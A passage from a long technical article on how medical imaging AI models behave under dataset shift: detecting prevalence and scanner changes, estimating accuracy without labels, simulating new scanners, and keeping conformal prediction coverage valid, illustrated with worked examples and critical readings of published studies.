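equals the old prevalence of diagnosis i. The software searches for the ratios that come closest to satisfying this for every diagnosis.

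In summer, patients flagged by the pneumonia model from earlier had a 47% chance of pneumonia, and unflagged patients had a 2.4% chance. In winter, the model flags 31% of patients. With ratios of 3 for pneumonia and 0.78 for no pneumonia, the expression is 0.258 for a flagged patient and 0.029 for an unflagged one. The winter average is 0.31 × 0.258 + 0.69 × 0.029 = 0.10. This equals the summer prevalence, so the ratios fit and the winter estimate is 3 × 10% = 30%.

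In the 2024 preprint, the procedure correctly identified 85% of prevalence shifts with 500 images and 95% with 1,000. It identified 89% of acquisition shifts with 500 images, or 250 examinations for mammography. Mixed shifts were harder to identify. The procedure got 85% of them right with 1,000 images, and averages ranged from 75% to 100% depending on the dataset and the shift. The 2025 conference version has somewhat different averages, such as 91% for prevalence shifts with 500 images.

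Roschewitz and colleagues created all these shifts by resampling existing collections, and many of them were large. In one, pneumonia rose from 4% to 20% of the images. Detecting smaller shifts requires larger batches.

The paper acknowledges that its procedure can't tell a population shift from an acquisition shift. A higher proportion of women and a new scanner both count as covariate shift, although the first might call for a separate threshold for each sex and the second for a separate threshold for each scanner. The paper suggests adding statistics from the metadata, but these help only if the hospital records the attribute that changed. The tests also can't confirm a covariate shift in the strict sense, because they don't use the diagnoses for the new images.

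In the conference's published reviews of the paper, one reviewer at first recommended rejection, partly because a change in outputs could come from either a real change in prevalence or a model that generalises poorly. The authors replied that they also compare image features for this reason, and the reviewer then recommended acceptance. Another reviewer objected that the paper hadn't tested whether knowing the type of shift leads to a better correction. In response to the reviews, the authors also replaced the preprint's definition of prevalence shift with the usual one.

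### One flagged share, several explanations

The first reviewer's objection still has force when the model's outputs are the only evidence about prevalence. The share of patients that a model flags is

prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity).

For the pneumonia model in summer, this is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 17%. If the share rises to 31%, the hospital has one equation with three unknowns. Even if sensitivity is still 80%, many combinations of the other two fit:

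| Prevalence | Specificity | Flagged patients who are ill | Correct calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 77% | 87% |
| 20% | 81% | 52% | 81% |
| 10% | 74% | 26% | 75% |

Suppose the last row is true, because a new scanner makes healthy lungs look cloudy. An estimate that assumes the old sensitivity and specificity would put prevalence at (0.31 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 30%. After resampling to 30% prevalence, the share of positive calls would match, but the feature test would probably still detect the new scanner. Comparing features would therefore keep the hospital from blaming prevalence alone, but the hospital would still report a mixed shift that includes a rise in pneumonia that never happened.

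The full probabilities contain more information than positive and negative calls. Suppose 50% of ill patients and 2% of healthy ones get a probability above 0.8. At a prevalence of 30%, 16.4% of all patients would be above 0.8. If the scanner only pushes healthy patients from just below the threshold for a positive call to just above it, the figure would be 6.8%. The output test could distinguish the two situations in a large enough batch.

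But some scanner effects would still be indistinguishable from a rise in prevalence using the outputs alone, however large the batch. If the new scanner gave 22% of healthy patients the same spread of probabilities as ill patients, the share above 0.8 would also be 16.4%, and the shares above every other threshold would match too.

The hospital needs either an assumption or other evidence. It can assume that each diagnosis still looks the same on the images, which is reasonable if the equipment and software haven't changed. If an older scanner is still in use for similar patients, a rise on both machines suggests an outbreak, while a rise on only one suggests a fault. Laboratory tests for respiratory viruses could also help.

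Confirming the diagnoses of 50 randomly chosen flagged patients would show which change had occurred. About 39 would have pneumonia if prevalence had risen to 30%, compared with about 13 if only specificity had fallen. Chance would typically shift either count by only about three patients.

### An alarm without harm, and harm without an alarm

Even a correctly identified shift may leave accuracy unchanged. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tracked the performance of a model for 14 chest findings on 239,235 X-rays from a three-site Canadian hospital system, taken before and after COVID-19 appeared. A test that combined features with model outputs detected the disease's arrival after some delay, but the model's average AUC barely changed.

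In simulated shifts, Kore and colleagues found that sensitivity depended heavily on which patients they added. With 4,000 images, the combined test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18–35, but it needed a 30% increase to detect a shift towards patients over 65. It could detect a 40% increase in the share of men with 4,000 images, but never gave a significant result with 500. A small clinic may need months to collect 4,000 X-rays, and a harmful shift could affect many patients in that time.

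An alarm does sometimes coincide with a drop in accuracy. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a model that checks the position of feeding tubes on chest X-rays. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected a sudden change of X-ray manufacturer, and the model's AUC was lower on the new images.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, built a shift that could do no harm. The last layer of their chest X-ray networks computes each output as a weighted sum of 1,024 features, so some changes in the features cancel out. They made only changes of this kind, at three strengths in each of two networks, and the outputs stayed the same to more than 12 decimal places. The feature test flagged a shift in all six cases, and the output test in none.

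No hospital would see that exact change, but the two tests also gave different results on more familiar ones. When Badea and colleagues applied 30 alterations, such as blur, noise and changes in brightness, to the images, the feature test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output test in 52%. They then checked how well various signals predicted the rise in the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for ill, 0 for healthy). The average change in the model's probabilities predicted it best, with a typical error of 0.007, about half the error from guessing the average rise under other alterations. The feature signals did no better than this guess.

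The signals ranked differently when harm was defined as loss of AUC. The feature test's discrepancy was then the best signal, and the average change in probabilities was worse than guessing. Badea and colleagues had set a minimum AUC of 0.75 in advance, but the networks reached only 0.73 and 0.71. They also did not measure coverage, so a hospital can't tell from their results which signal would show that its prediction sets were failing.

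An output test can also miss real harm. At a prevalence of 10%, if sensitivity falls from 80% to 62% and specificity from 90% to 88%, the model still flags 17% of patients. But the share of ill patients it misses nearly doubles, from 20% to 38%.

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every week, will raise two or three false alarms a year even if nothing has shifted. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends control charts, which plot a summary of the data over time and mark its normal range. Widening that range reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real changes.

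### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods estimate the model's accuracy on new images directly, without identifying what has shifted. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use labelled reference cases to choose a confidence cutoff, set so that the share of cases above it equals the model's accuracy. If the model is right on 850 of 1,000 cases, the cutoff is the confidence that 850 cases exceed. If 78% of new images exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 78%. On general image benchmarks, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

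Dombrowski and colleagues describe several alternatives. One predicts the loss of accuracy from how far average confidence falls between the reference images and the new ones. Another alters the reference images in many ways, measures accuracy on each altered set and learns how accuracy falls as the features move away from those of the originals. For segmentation, reverse classification accuracy trains a small model on one new image and its predicted outline, then tests it on reference images with known outlines. If the predicted outline was good, the small model should do well on at least some of them.

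When Dombrowski and colleagues wrote their 2024 survey, nobody had tested the methods on medical image classifiers. According to Badea and colleagues, Flühmann and colleagues have since estimated full counts of true and false positives and negatives for chest X-rays, and found shifts under which the estimates fail. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) presents MOVAL, a confidence-based tool meant mainly for acquisition shifts. It also addresses class imbalance, which is common in medical data and which earlier confidence methods ignored. Its developers say it can inform a decision to deploy a model but can't guarantee safety. *Synthetic CT as a First Safeguard for Choosing Medical VLMs* (2026) measures each model's accuracy on artificial scans with known labels instead of relying on confidence.

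Confidence-based estimates assume that a given level of confidence implies the same accuracy on new images as on old ones. A network that becomes overconfident on a new scanner breaks this assumption, and its estimated accuracy can stay at 85% while its true accuracy falls. The pneumonia example shows that better statistics can't fully solve the problem. The scanner can produce exactly the same outputs as a rise in prevalence, but 87% of the calls are correct in one case and 75% in the other. Any estimate based only on outputs must therefore be wrong in at least one case. If each prediction set contained only the model's call, coverage would also be 87% or 75%.

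Unlabelled images are therefore more useful for deciding when to collect diagnoses than for replacing them. Kore and colleagues suggest using alarms to decide when to collect labels where these are expensive. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review, also recommends checking the model periodically on newly labelled cases and monitoring each patient group separately.

After an alarm, a hospital can also choose which images to label first. Dombrowski and colleagues report that Rabanser and colleagues proposed training a network to distinguish old images from new ones, then obtaining diagnoses only for the images it most confidently identifies as new. If the diagnostic model does badly on these, the shift is probably harmful. But they are the least typical images in the batch, so the error rate on them may be far from the rate for all patients. To estimate accuracy or coverage for the whole batch, the hospital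 needs diagnoses for a random sample of it.

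## Simulating a shift before it happens

A hospital waiting for a new scanner has no images from it, diagnosed or undiagnosed, but it can alter its existing images to resemble those the scanner will produce. If the alteration preserves the signs of disease, the original diagnoses still apply. The hospital could then alter 1,000 diagnosed scans, build a prediction set for each and count how many sets contain the diagnosis.

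The count is only as good as the simulation. Researchers have tried several ways of producing such images, and one way of avoiding simulation altogether:

| Approach | What stays fixed | What it needs | How to check its realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple perturbation, such as blur | Anatomy and diagnosis | No metadata | Compare with real images taken at a matching setting |
| Model of the acquisition chain | The patient's tissue, or a virtual patient | The original scan's settings, or the new scanner's specifications | Scan volunteers or a phantom at the simulated settings |
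| Text-guided editing | Regions that the researcher marks | Outlines of the disease or device, but no scanner field | Test a model that is known to be robust |
| Counterfactual image | Anatomy, as far as the software preserves it | Images from both scanners, with the scanner on record | Compare with results on real images from the new scanner |
| Imaging the same patient or slide twice | The patient or slide itself | Access to both machines | The images are real, but they must line up |

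### Brightness, contrast and blur

Simple perturbations apply a fixed formula to the pixels. Gamma correction, for example, raises each pixel value, scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (white), to a power. With a power of 1.7, a mid-grey pixel of 0.5 becomes 0.31, while black and white stay the same.

In *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification*, Islam, Li and Glocker (2023) applied gamma correction and changes in contrast, brightness, sharpness and blur, each at six strengths, to chest X-rays and skin images. The AUC mostly held steady, but at a fixed threshold the sensitivity and false-positive rate changed, sometimes by different amounts for different patient groups. This is the same pattern as in the Scottish upgrade, and finding it required no scanner records.

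A model can also pass a simulated test because it was trained on the same kind of change. Developers often vary brightness and contrast at random during training, and Islam and colleagues found that this made networks more robust to those changes. Passing a brightness test after such training is therefore little evidence that a model will work on images from a new detector. The tester also has to choose a change strong enough to reveal a problem but not so strong that no radiologist would accept the images.

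### Calculating what another setting would produce

For some scanners, physics gives the effect of a setting. Posselt, Avci and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation of acquisition shifts*, did this for FLAIR scans, a type of MRI used to find multiple sclerosis lesions. The signal from a tissue is

s = ρ · (1 − 2e^(−TI/T1) + e^(−(TR − TE_last)/T1)) · e^(−TE/T2).

Here ρ, T1 and T2 are properties of the tissue. The inversion time TI, the echo time TE, the repetition time TR and the time of the last echo, TE_last, are properties of the scan. In healthy volunteers, T2 was about 94 ms in white matter and 111 ms in grey matter. Cutting the echo time from 112 to 84 ms therefore brightens white matter by 35% and grey matter by 29%. A single brightness control can't reproduce this difference. Lesions have a longer T2 than the white matter around them, so a shorter echo time makes them stand out less.

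The software starts from a real scan and estimates how much of each tissue every pixel contains. It then uses an equation to compute the signal at the original settings, and stores the difference between the real scan and the computed signal as a texture map. To simulate another protocol, it recomputes the signal with that protocol's times and adds the texture back.

To check the result, Posselt and colleagues scanned ten volunteers with five protocols, simulated four of the protocols from the fifth, and compared the simulations with the real scans. The average signal was off by 12–19% in white matter, 7–9% in grey matter and 22–75% in the fluid around the brain. They attribute the white-matter error mainly to poor estimates of T2. Two lesion-finding networks performed almost identically on real scans and on simulations at the original settings, but this is weak evidence, because the texture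 map makes those two sets of images nearly the same by construction.

They then simulated 49 combinations of echo and inversion time for 20 patients. The networks did worse at short times, and a smooth curve fitted the results closely. Across the settings that hospitals use, the two times matter about equally. For one network, the curve gives an F1 score (a measure that combines missed lesions and false alarms) of about 0.64 at the original settings. Cutting the echo time from 140 to 84 ms lowers the score to about 0.33, and cutting the inversion time from 2,800 to 2,200 ms lowers it to about 0.37. Posselt and colleagues conclude that echo time matters more, but they compare effects per millisecond, and inversion time varies over a range about ten times as wide.

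The method needs the settings of the original scan but no images from the new protocol. Only one of the six public datasets that Posselt and colleagues used supplied all of those settings.

A simulation can also replace the patient. In *ISIT-GEN*, Yu, Choi and colleagues (2025) built 266 virtual patients from CT scans and inserted heart defects into 131 of them. They then simulated scans of each patient on GE, Philips and Siemens scanners, using a program that tracks individual photons. The model they tested, which had been trained only on GE data, corrects heart scans for radiation that the body absorbs. On all three scanners, an observer program detected defects about as well after the model's correction as after the standard one, which requires an extra CT scan. Imaging a real patient on three machines would require repeated doses of radioactive tracer, and nobody would know for certain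 where the defects were. But the virtual tracer did not move during the scan, the observer program was given the location to check, and the researchers didn't compare the simulated images with real ones from the three scanners.

### Searching for the worst combination

Images also change after they leave the scanner. *CoDA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) chains three stages: uneven shading that acquisition can cause, changes in reconstruction and display, and the resizing and compression that happen when someone exports a file. For each image, it searches for the settings most likely to make a model fail, while requiring a minimum structural similarity to the original.

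One of the models Chen and colleagues tested, BioMed-CLIP, classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions. Its accuracy on brain MRI fell from 81.5% on the original images to 75.5% with shading alone, 57.0% with display changes alone, 76.5% with export changes alone and 44.0% with the full search. They take this as evidence that the stages reduce accuracy more in combination. That is plausible, but the full search kept the most harmful of seven options for each image, and three of those options were the single stages, so accuracy could hardly have been higher with the full search than with any single stage.

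The 44.0% accuracy is not a forecast of clinical performance. Half the images showed disease, so guessing would give 50%. Accuracy falls below that because the search uses the true diagnosis to choose settings separately for each image, which no hospital's software does. When an altered image is too dissimilar from the original, the method blends the two, and the blend may not match the output of any real processing chain. The individual steps are realistic, but the shift as a whole is not clinically plausible, because no event in a clinic would produce it. The search is useful for finding weaknesses that deserve a more realistic test.

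### Editing an image with words

Some shifts change what an image shows. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) simulate these shifts with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise into images step by step, guided by text. They trained it on 487,680 chest X-rays paired with report summaries or lists of findings.

To remove a collapsed lung from an X-ray with RadEdit, the user supplies a prompt describing a normal chest, an "edit" mask over the collapsed area and a "keep" mask over anything that must stay unchanged. The keep mask matters because doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so the two usually appear together in the training data. An earlier editing method without masks removed the drain along with the disease. RadEdit restores the original content under the keep mask after each editing step. It lets the area outside both masks change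 slightly to avoid visible seams.

Pérez-García and colleagues used image editing to produce 628 images with a drain but no collapsed lung, while the real test set had only 16. A classifier that was 93.3% accurate on the real test set was only 17.9% accurate on the edited images, so it had apparently learned to detect drains. In another test, all the COVID-19 cases came from a Spanish collection and all the negative cases from an American one. When the researchers edited the disease out of the Spanish images, accuracy fell from 99.1% to 5.5%, because the classifier had learned to recognise the source.

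Faulty editing could also cause such drops. As a control, the researchers trained a second COVID-19 classifier on positive and negative cases from the same Spanish collection. It scored 74.4% on the real test set and 76.0% on the edited images, so the edits themselves did little harm. In the control for collapsed lungs, the stronger classifier fell from 93.7% to 81.7%, and the experiment can't show how much of that drop came from a remaining dependence on drains and how much from poor editing.

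RadEdit doesn't need scanner metadata, but someone must outline the disease and guess in advance which shortcut to test. It is also poorly suited to simulating a new scanner. The text it learned from describes medical findings, so a prompt that names a manufacturer is unlikely to produce images that look like that manufacturer's.

### What the same patient would look like on another scanner

Stammel and colleagues simulate the scanner directly. They train a generator on images labelled with the scanner and, for chest X-rays, the patient's recorded sex, but not with the diagnosis. It learns to compress each image into latent variables, a set of numbers from which it can rebuild the image when told the scanner and sex. The test then works as follows:

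1. Infer the latent variables of an existing image.
2. Keep them, but change the recorded scanner from A to B, or change the recorded sex.
3. Decode the result into a new image, called a counterfactual.
4. Run the diagnostic model on the counterfactuals and compare its performance with that on the originals.

Keeping the latent variables should preserve the anatomy, while the new scanner label changes the appearance. To check the predictions, Stammel and colleagues used PadChest, the Spanish X-ray collection from the previous section. They trained pneumonia classifiers on images from one manufacturer, Philips or IDC, and tested them on real images from the other. They trained 18 classifiers in total, using three network designs and three random starts for each training manufacturer. They measured average precision, which is higher when a model ranks ill patients first. Because average precision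 also depends on how common the disease is, they matched the real test groups by pneumonia status and age.

They repeated the experiment with recorded sex, with both attributes at once, and with breast density on the EMBED mammograms, where performance was measured by AUC:

| Shift | Correlation with real change, counterfactuals | Same, best simple perturbation | Counterfactuals right about gain or loss |
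|---|---|---|---|
| PadChest, scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 | 100% |
| PadChest, recorded sex | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 83% |
| PadChest, both | 0.95 | 0.44 | 100% |
| EMBED, scanner | 0.69 | Lower | 96% |

A change of scanner can improve performance. Classifiers trained on Philips images did better on IDC images than on new Philips images. The counterfactuals predicted this gain, but the simple perturbations did not. The counterfactuals were less accurate about its size, with an average error of 0.032 in average precision, about the same as for blur (0.031). For the move to Philips, where performance fell, the counterfactuals' error was 0.017, compared with at least 0.041 for every simple perturbation.

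On EMBED, the counterfactuals underestimated the loss, most of all for the Senograph 2000D, an older scanner. The latent variables may have retained some of the original scanner's look, which would make the simulated change too small.

### How much a correlation of 0.93 proves

Stammel and colleagues acknowledge that the 18 results behind this figure are not independent, and they report no significance tests. Nine classifiers share each group of test patients, so a peculiarity of one group affects all nine results. One of the two groups had only 121 images with pneumonia.

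The results also form two clusters, losses on Philips and gains on IDC. A simulation that gets the two directions right will have a high correlation even if it can't tell a robust classifier from a fragile one. Stammel and colleagues also report Kendall's coefficient, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It allows a rough check:

1. Eighteen classifiers make 153 pairs. In 81 of these, the two classifiers moved in opposite directions between the manufacturers.
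2. If every classifier lost on Philips and gained on IDC, in both the real and the simulated tests, all 81 pairs agree.
3. The coefficient was 0.49, so agreements outnumbered disagreements by about 75.
4. The other 72 pairs must therefore contain about 33 agreements and 39 disagreements.

The simulation was apparently no better than chance at identifying which of two classifiers would handle the same change of scanner better. A hospital needs that comparison when choosing between two products for its new scanner. The result for recorded sex is more encouraging, since its coefficient of 0.70 implies that at least 49 of the 72 pairs agreed.

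The comparison with simple perturbations was also uneven, because the generator was trained on unlabelled images from the target scanner, while the perturbations used one fixed strength for every scanner. Adjusting brightness and contrast to match those same images might have done better than 0.30.

The generator may also have learned more than the scanner's effect. Pneumonia was about three times as common in the test images from one manufacturer as in those from the other (6.1% against 2.0%). A generator given the scanner but not the diagnosis could learn that one machine's images tend to show more signs of disease, and add those signs to the counterfactuals. Stammel and colleagues assume that the scanner and recorded sex are the only relevant causes to model, but acknowledge that such assumptions may not hold. They also caution that changing the recorded sex may change other things associated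 with it, such as how staff took the image.

Their method therefore removes the need for diagnosed images from the target scanner, the most expensive kind, but the hospital still needs many images from that scanner and a record of which ones they are. If the scanner field is missing, a classifier could fill it in, but some of its labels would be wrong. In the earlier two-scanner example, 40 of the 220 images labelled B came from A, so a generator trained on those labels would learn a weakened version of the difference between the scanners.

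### Scanning the same thing twice

Laboratories can avoid simulation by scanning the same glass slide on several machines. *SCORPION* (2025) provides 480 tissue regions from 48 slides, each scanned on five scanners and aligned by software. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) uses 323 lung-cancer specimens scanned on six devices, and *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025) uses prostate slides scanned on three. If a model's diagnosis changes between two scans of one slide, at least one of the two diagnoses must be wrong, even when the true diagnosis is unknown.

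A laboratory usually knows the diagnoses for its archived slides, so rescanning them on a new machine gives it labelled images from that machine before using it for new patients. These images would not show the effect of a change in cutting or staining, because the slides were cut and stained before either scan.

Scanning the same patient on several machines is difficult. *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2025), a survey, describes studies in which volunteers travel between scanners as direct and reliable, but costly and small. One such study scanned 20 healthy people on six scanners. Because healthy people have no tumours to detect, these scans are better for checking a simulator than for measuring a model's sensitivity. For CT, a phantom can replace the volunteer. *A Multi-Centric Anthropomorphic 3D CT Phantom-Based Benchmark Dataset for Harmonization* (2025) includes phantom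 scans from 13 scanners at several doses and reconstructions.

### Criteria for a realistic simulation

No single check is enough, but a hospital could reasonably ask a developer for evidence on these points:

1. At the original settings, the simulator returns the original image. Failing this is disqualifying, though passing it proves little.
2. At other settings, the simulated image matches a real scan of the same volunteer, phantom or slide.
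3. Radiologists who don't know which images are simulated find them fit for diagnosis and reach the same diagnosis as on the originals. Stammel and colleagues leave this to future work.
4. A model that has proved robust on real images also holds up on simulated ones.
5. Where diagnosed images from a second scanner exist, the predicted change in performance matches the real one in size as well as direction, for each scanner separately.

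Similarity scores are a poor substitute for the last point, since Yu and colleagues note that general measures of image quality can disagree with performance on the clinical task. Software can't yet replace radiologists in judging images either. Chen and colleagues tested whether multimodal language models could assess if images were technically authentic, and the medical models scored 0% on the altered images.

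### A scanner that nobody has used

A counterfactual generator cannot imitate a machine whose images were not in its training data, and Stammel and colleagues claim only to predict shifts represented there. Learning how scanners differ in general might help. Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, train on slides scanned twice and then use other regions of a new slide to predict how the scanner has altered the region of interest. Across the five SCORPION scanners, this reduced the average distance between the embeddings of two scans of the same tissue by 16.3–38.5%. Using regions from the same slide also helped with a scanner left out of training. But most of the distance remained, and a smaller distance doesn't guarantee a better diagnosis.

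Simulating images with the signal equation can go further beyond the data, because the equation also works for settings that no scanner in the archive has used. A hospital can then work out which settings are safe before choosing a scanner. On the curve for the MRI network described earlier, with the inversion time at 2,800 ms, the F1 score stays within 0.1 of its original value for echo times between about 113 and 150 ms, where 150 ms is the longest echo time in the volunteer scans. Posselt and colleagues warn that the study had too few patients to establish exact limits, but the approach would work with more.

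The map covers only the effects included in the equation. A new scanner with an echo time of 120 ms would pass, but it might also sharpen edges or suppress noise using methods the manufacturer keeps secret. A phantom scan from the manufacturer's showroom could reveal some of these differences before the hospital signs the contract.

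## Why a guarantee for one known shift is not enough

A phantom scan can show how a new scanner changes an image, but not whether prediction sets for patients scanned on it will still contain the correct diagnosis. Pathologists can test this directly by scanning the same slide on two scanners. Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) did this in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, with 449 slides of prostate tissue from a screening trial in Stockholm. They trained and calibrated a cancer-detection model on other slides from one scanner, then built prediction sets for both scanners' images of the 449 slides. They also repeated the experiment with the scanners' roles swapped.

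A model trained on images from an Aperio scanner produced a set of possible diagnoses for each image. These sets were valid on Aperio images, meaning that they left out the true diagnosis about as often as the researchers had allowed. On images from a Hamamatsu scanner, they left it out too often at every error rate the researchers chose. Both scanners had imaged the same tissue, with the same stain and the same diagnosis from the pathologist, so the change of scanner must have caused the failure.

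A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the model's predictions needed 49 slides to detect the difference. It needed only 10 slides from one outside laboratory and 12 from another, which both prepared and scanned their own slides. The share of benign biopsies also differed at these laboratories (33% and 71%, compared with 56% among the calibration cases), so scanning and staining may not explain the whole difference.

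Unusual tissue caused a smaller failure. Olsson and colleagues collected 179 biopsies of rare cancers and of benign tissue that resembles cancer, and set the tolerated error rate at 0.1%. The prediction sets left out the true diagnosis three times, an error rate of 1.7%, or about 17 times the promised rate. The sets were still useful, and the researchers count the result as a success, because the model without them made 44 errors, while the sets marked 143 biopsies as uncertain.

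Mehrtens and colleagues trained a tumour classifier on images from three of the five clinics in Camelyon17, a public collection of lymph-node slides, and it lost coverage on images from the other two. Coverage returned to its target when they recomputed the threshold from 1,000 images from the new clinics. But these images were small squares cut from slides, and the experiment used only 50 slides across all five clinics. Many test squares therefore probably came from the same slides as the calibration squares, which makes the test easier than one on new patients.

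Larger failures have occurred with patient records. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of kidney disease, coverage was 22–25% on a second dataset, against a target of 90%. One model still gave a single label for every patient, so its predictions looked as certain as before. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a COVID-19 study that also used tabular data, reported coverage of 84% to nearly 100% on validation data and 12% to 100% on later test data.

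### Weighting the calibration cases

When a hospital knows how its new patients differ from the calibration cases, it can correct the threshold. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration case a weight equal to its density ratio, which is how many times more likely such a case is at deployment than in the calibration data. Write w(x) for the ratio at image x. Split conformal prediction then uses the smallest threshold t for which

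Σ w(Xᵢ) over cases with score ≤ t ≥ (1 − α) · [Σ w(Xⱼ) over all cases + w(x)].

The last term is the new image's own weight, which the method places at a score of infinity. If every weight is 1, the formula gives the ordinary threshold.

Suppose a hospital has 100 calibration cases, half of them from patients under 65, and opens a clinic where 80% of patients are older. Older patients get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and younger ones 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The ordinary threshold is the 91st score, say 0.80, with nine scores above it, eight from older patients and one from a younger patient. For a new older patient:

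1. The total weight is 50 × 1.6 + 50 × 0.4 + 1.6 = 101.6, so at most 10.16 may lie above the threshold.
2. The weight above 0.80 is 8 × 1.6 + 0.4 + 1.6 = 14.8, which is too much.
3. If the three lowest of the nine scores belong to older patients, raising the threshold to the third of them leaves 10.0 above it, which is enough.

The correction makes the threshold less precise. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of cases is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 100²/136, so the 100 weighted cases give about as much precision as 74 unweighted ones.

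Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. With a 90% coverage target, ordinary sets covered 82.2% of the shifted cases. Weighting raised coverage to 90.8% with the true ratios and 91.0% with estimated ones.

For a prevalence shift, the weight depends on the diagnosis instead of the image. Angelopoulos and colleagues present the two corrections as one method with different ratios. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, calculate the weight by dividing each diagnosis's new frequency by its old one. In the earlier winter pneumonia example, a calibration case with pneumonia gets a weight of 3 and any other case gets 0.78. Because the new patient's diagnosis is unknown, the method tries each possible diagnosis with its corresponding weight, so the threshold can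 differ slightly between diagnoses.

Each correction has its own requirements:

| | Weighting by density ratio | Weighting by class frequency |
|---|---|---|
| What must stay the same | The probability of each diagnosis given the image | The appearance of each diagnosis |
| What the hospital must know | The density ratio for every image | The old and new frequency of each diagnosis |
| What the calibration data must include | Every kind of image that occurs at deployment | Every diagnosis that occurs at deployment |

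With a separate threshold for each diagnosis, there is no need to know how common each diagnosis is. Podkopaev and Ramdas show that these thresholds maintain their coverage under any mix of diagnoses, but the prediction sets tend to be larger.

### Density ratios for images

Age takes only a few values, so a hospital can count the patients in each age group. A chest X-ray of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 262,144 pixel values, and no archive contains enough images to estimate how common each combination of them is. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore expect covariate shift to be harder to correct than label shift.

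The usual way to estimate the density ratio is to train a classifier to distinguish old images from new ones. If it gives an image probability p of being new, and the two groups are the same size, the ratio is p/(1 − p). When p is close to 1, a small error in it changes the ratio greatly, since p = 0.98 gives 49 and p = 0.99 gives 99. A few large ratios can also weaken the guarantee. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes weighting as the standard tool for covariate shift and gives an example in which one small group has a ratio of 21 and everyone else about 0.99. Some bounds on the coverage from a given calibration sample depend on the largest ratio, so in this example 2,100 calibration cases count as only 100.

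If every image carries a recognisable mark of its scanner, such as a distinctive noise pattern, a good classifier will give old images a probability of 0 and new ones a probability of 1. The calibration cases then have no weight and the new image has infinite weight, so the prediction set must include every label, which makes it useless. Even with only five variables, one of the classifiers that Tibshirani and colleagues used was completely certain in about 2% of cases. They limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99 to avoid infinite weights.

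The same limit would not help a hospital whose two scanners are perfectly distinguishable. Each calibration image would have a weight of 1/99 and the new image a weight of 99. The prediction set cannot exclude anything until the calibration cases have 90% of the total weight, which takes 9 × 99 × 99 = 88,209 cases. With many more cases, the threshold approaches the uncorrected one, because all the calibration images have the same weight.

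A hospital could instead estimate the ratio from a few summary numbers, such as the model's probabilities. Images from the two scanners would then overlap, but the guarantee would hold only if patients with the same probabilities had the same chance of each diagnosis on both scanners. A new scanner often changes that chance, as in the earlier lung-nodule example.

The problem is easier when only a recorded characteristic, such as age or sex, has changed. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that if images from patients of the same sex have the same distribution at two hospitals, the ratio for the whole image reduces to the ratio for sex, so the second hospital has to supply only the percentage of women. This is why counting older patients was enough in the new clinic example, but it would not be enough if the clinic also had a different scanner.

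### The argument for naming a class of shifts

These corrections help when the hospital knows the shift. A general guarantee for a medical imaging model needs more, for reasons that form a short argument:

1. Whoever issues the guarantee does not know the deployment distribution.
2. A correction for one deployment distribution can fail on another.
3. No informative prediction set keeps its coverage under every possible distribution.
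4. The guarantee must therefore name a class of shifts that is larger than one distribution and smaller than all of them.

A guarantee for one known shift is not enough for most products sold to many hospitals. The Scottish breast-screening service, for example, used machines on which the developers had not evaluated their product, and later upgraded the software. Correcting for one shift is enough when a single hospital opens a clinic with a known age mix and the same equipment, and nothing else changes.

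To illustrate the second premise, suppose the scores of true diagnoses follow a normal distribution on three scanners. On scanner A the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. On scanner B the mean is 0.5 higher, and on scanner C it is 1 higher. With enough calibration cases, the coverage of each threshold is:

| Threshold | Coverage on A | Coverage on B | Coverage on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28, right for A | 90% | 78% | 61% |
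| 1.78, right for B | 96% | 90% | 78% |
| 2.28, right for C | 99% | 96% | 90% |

A hospital that corrects perfectly for scanner B and then receives scanner C has 78% coverage, the same as if it had calibrated on A and received B. Using the threshold for C would protect patients on all three scanners but make the sets on A larger than necessary. Suppose wrong labels on A have a mean score of 2.5, with the same spread. The threshold for A includes each wrong label for 11% of patients, and the threshold for C includes it for 41%. If there are three wrong labels, the average set on A would contain 1.24 of them with the threshold for C, instead of 0.33.

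Olsson and colleagues used a separate threshold for each diagnosis, so their method's guarantee covered any change in prevalence, but the method failed on images from a new scanner.

Correcting for the wrong kind of shift can be worse than doing nothing. Suppose 10% of patients are ill. Healthy patients' scores have a mean of 0 and ill patients' scores have a mean of −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.23 covers 90% of patients. A new scanner then raises healthy patients' scores by 0.5, and coverage drops to 79%. If the hospital mistakes this for a rise in prevalence to 30%, it recalculates the threshold with more weight on ill patients, whose scores are lower. The threshold falls to 1.10, and coverage drops further to 75%.

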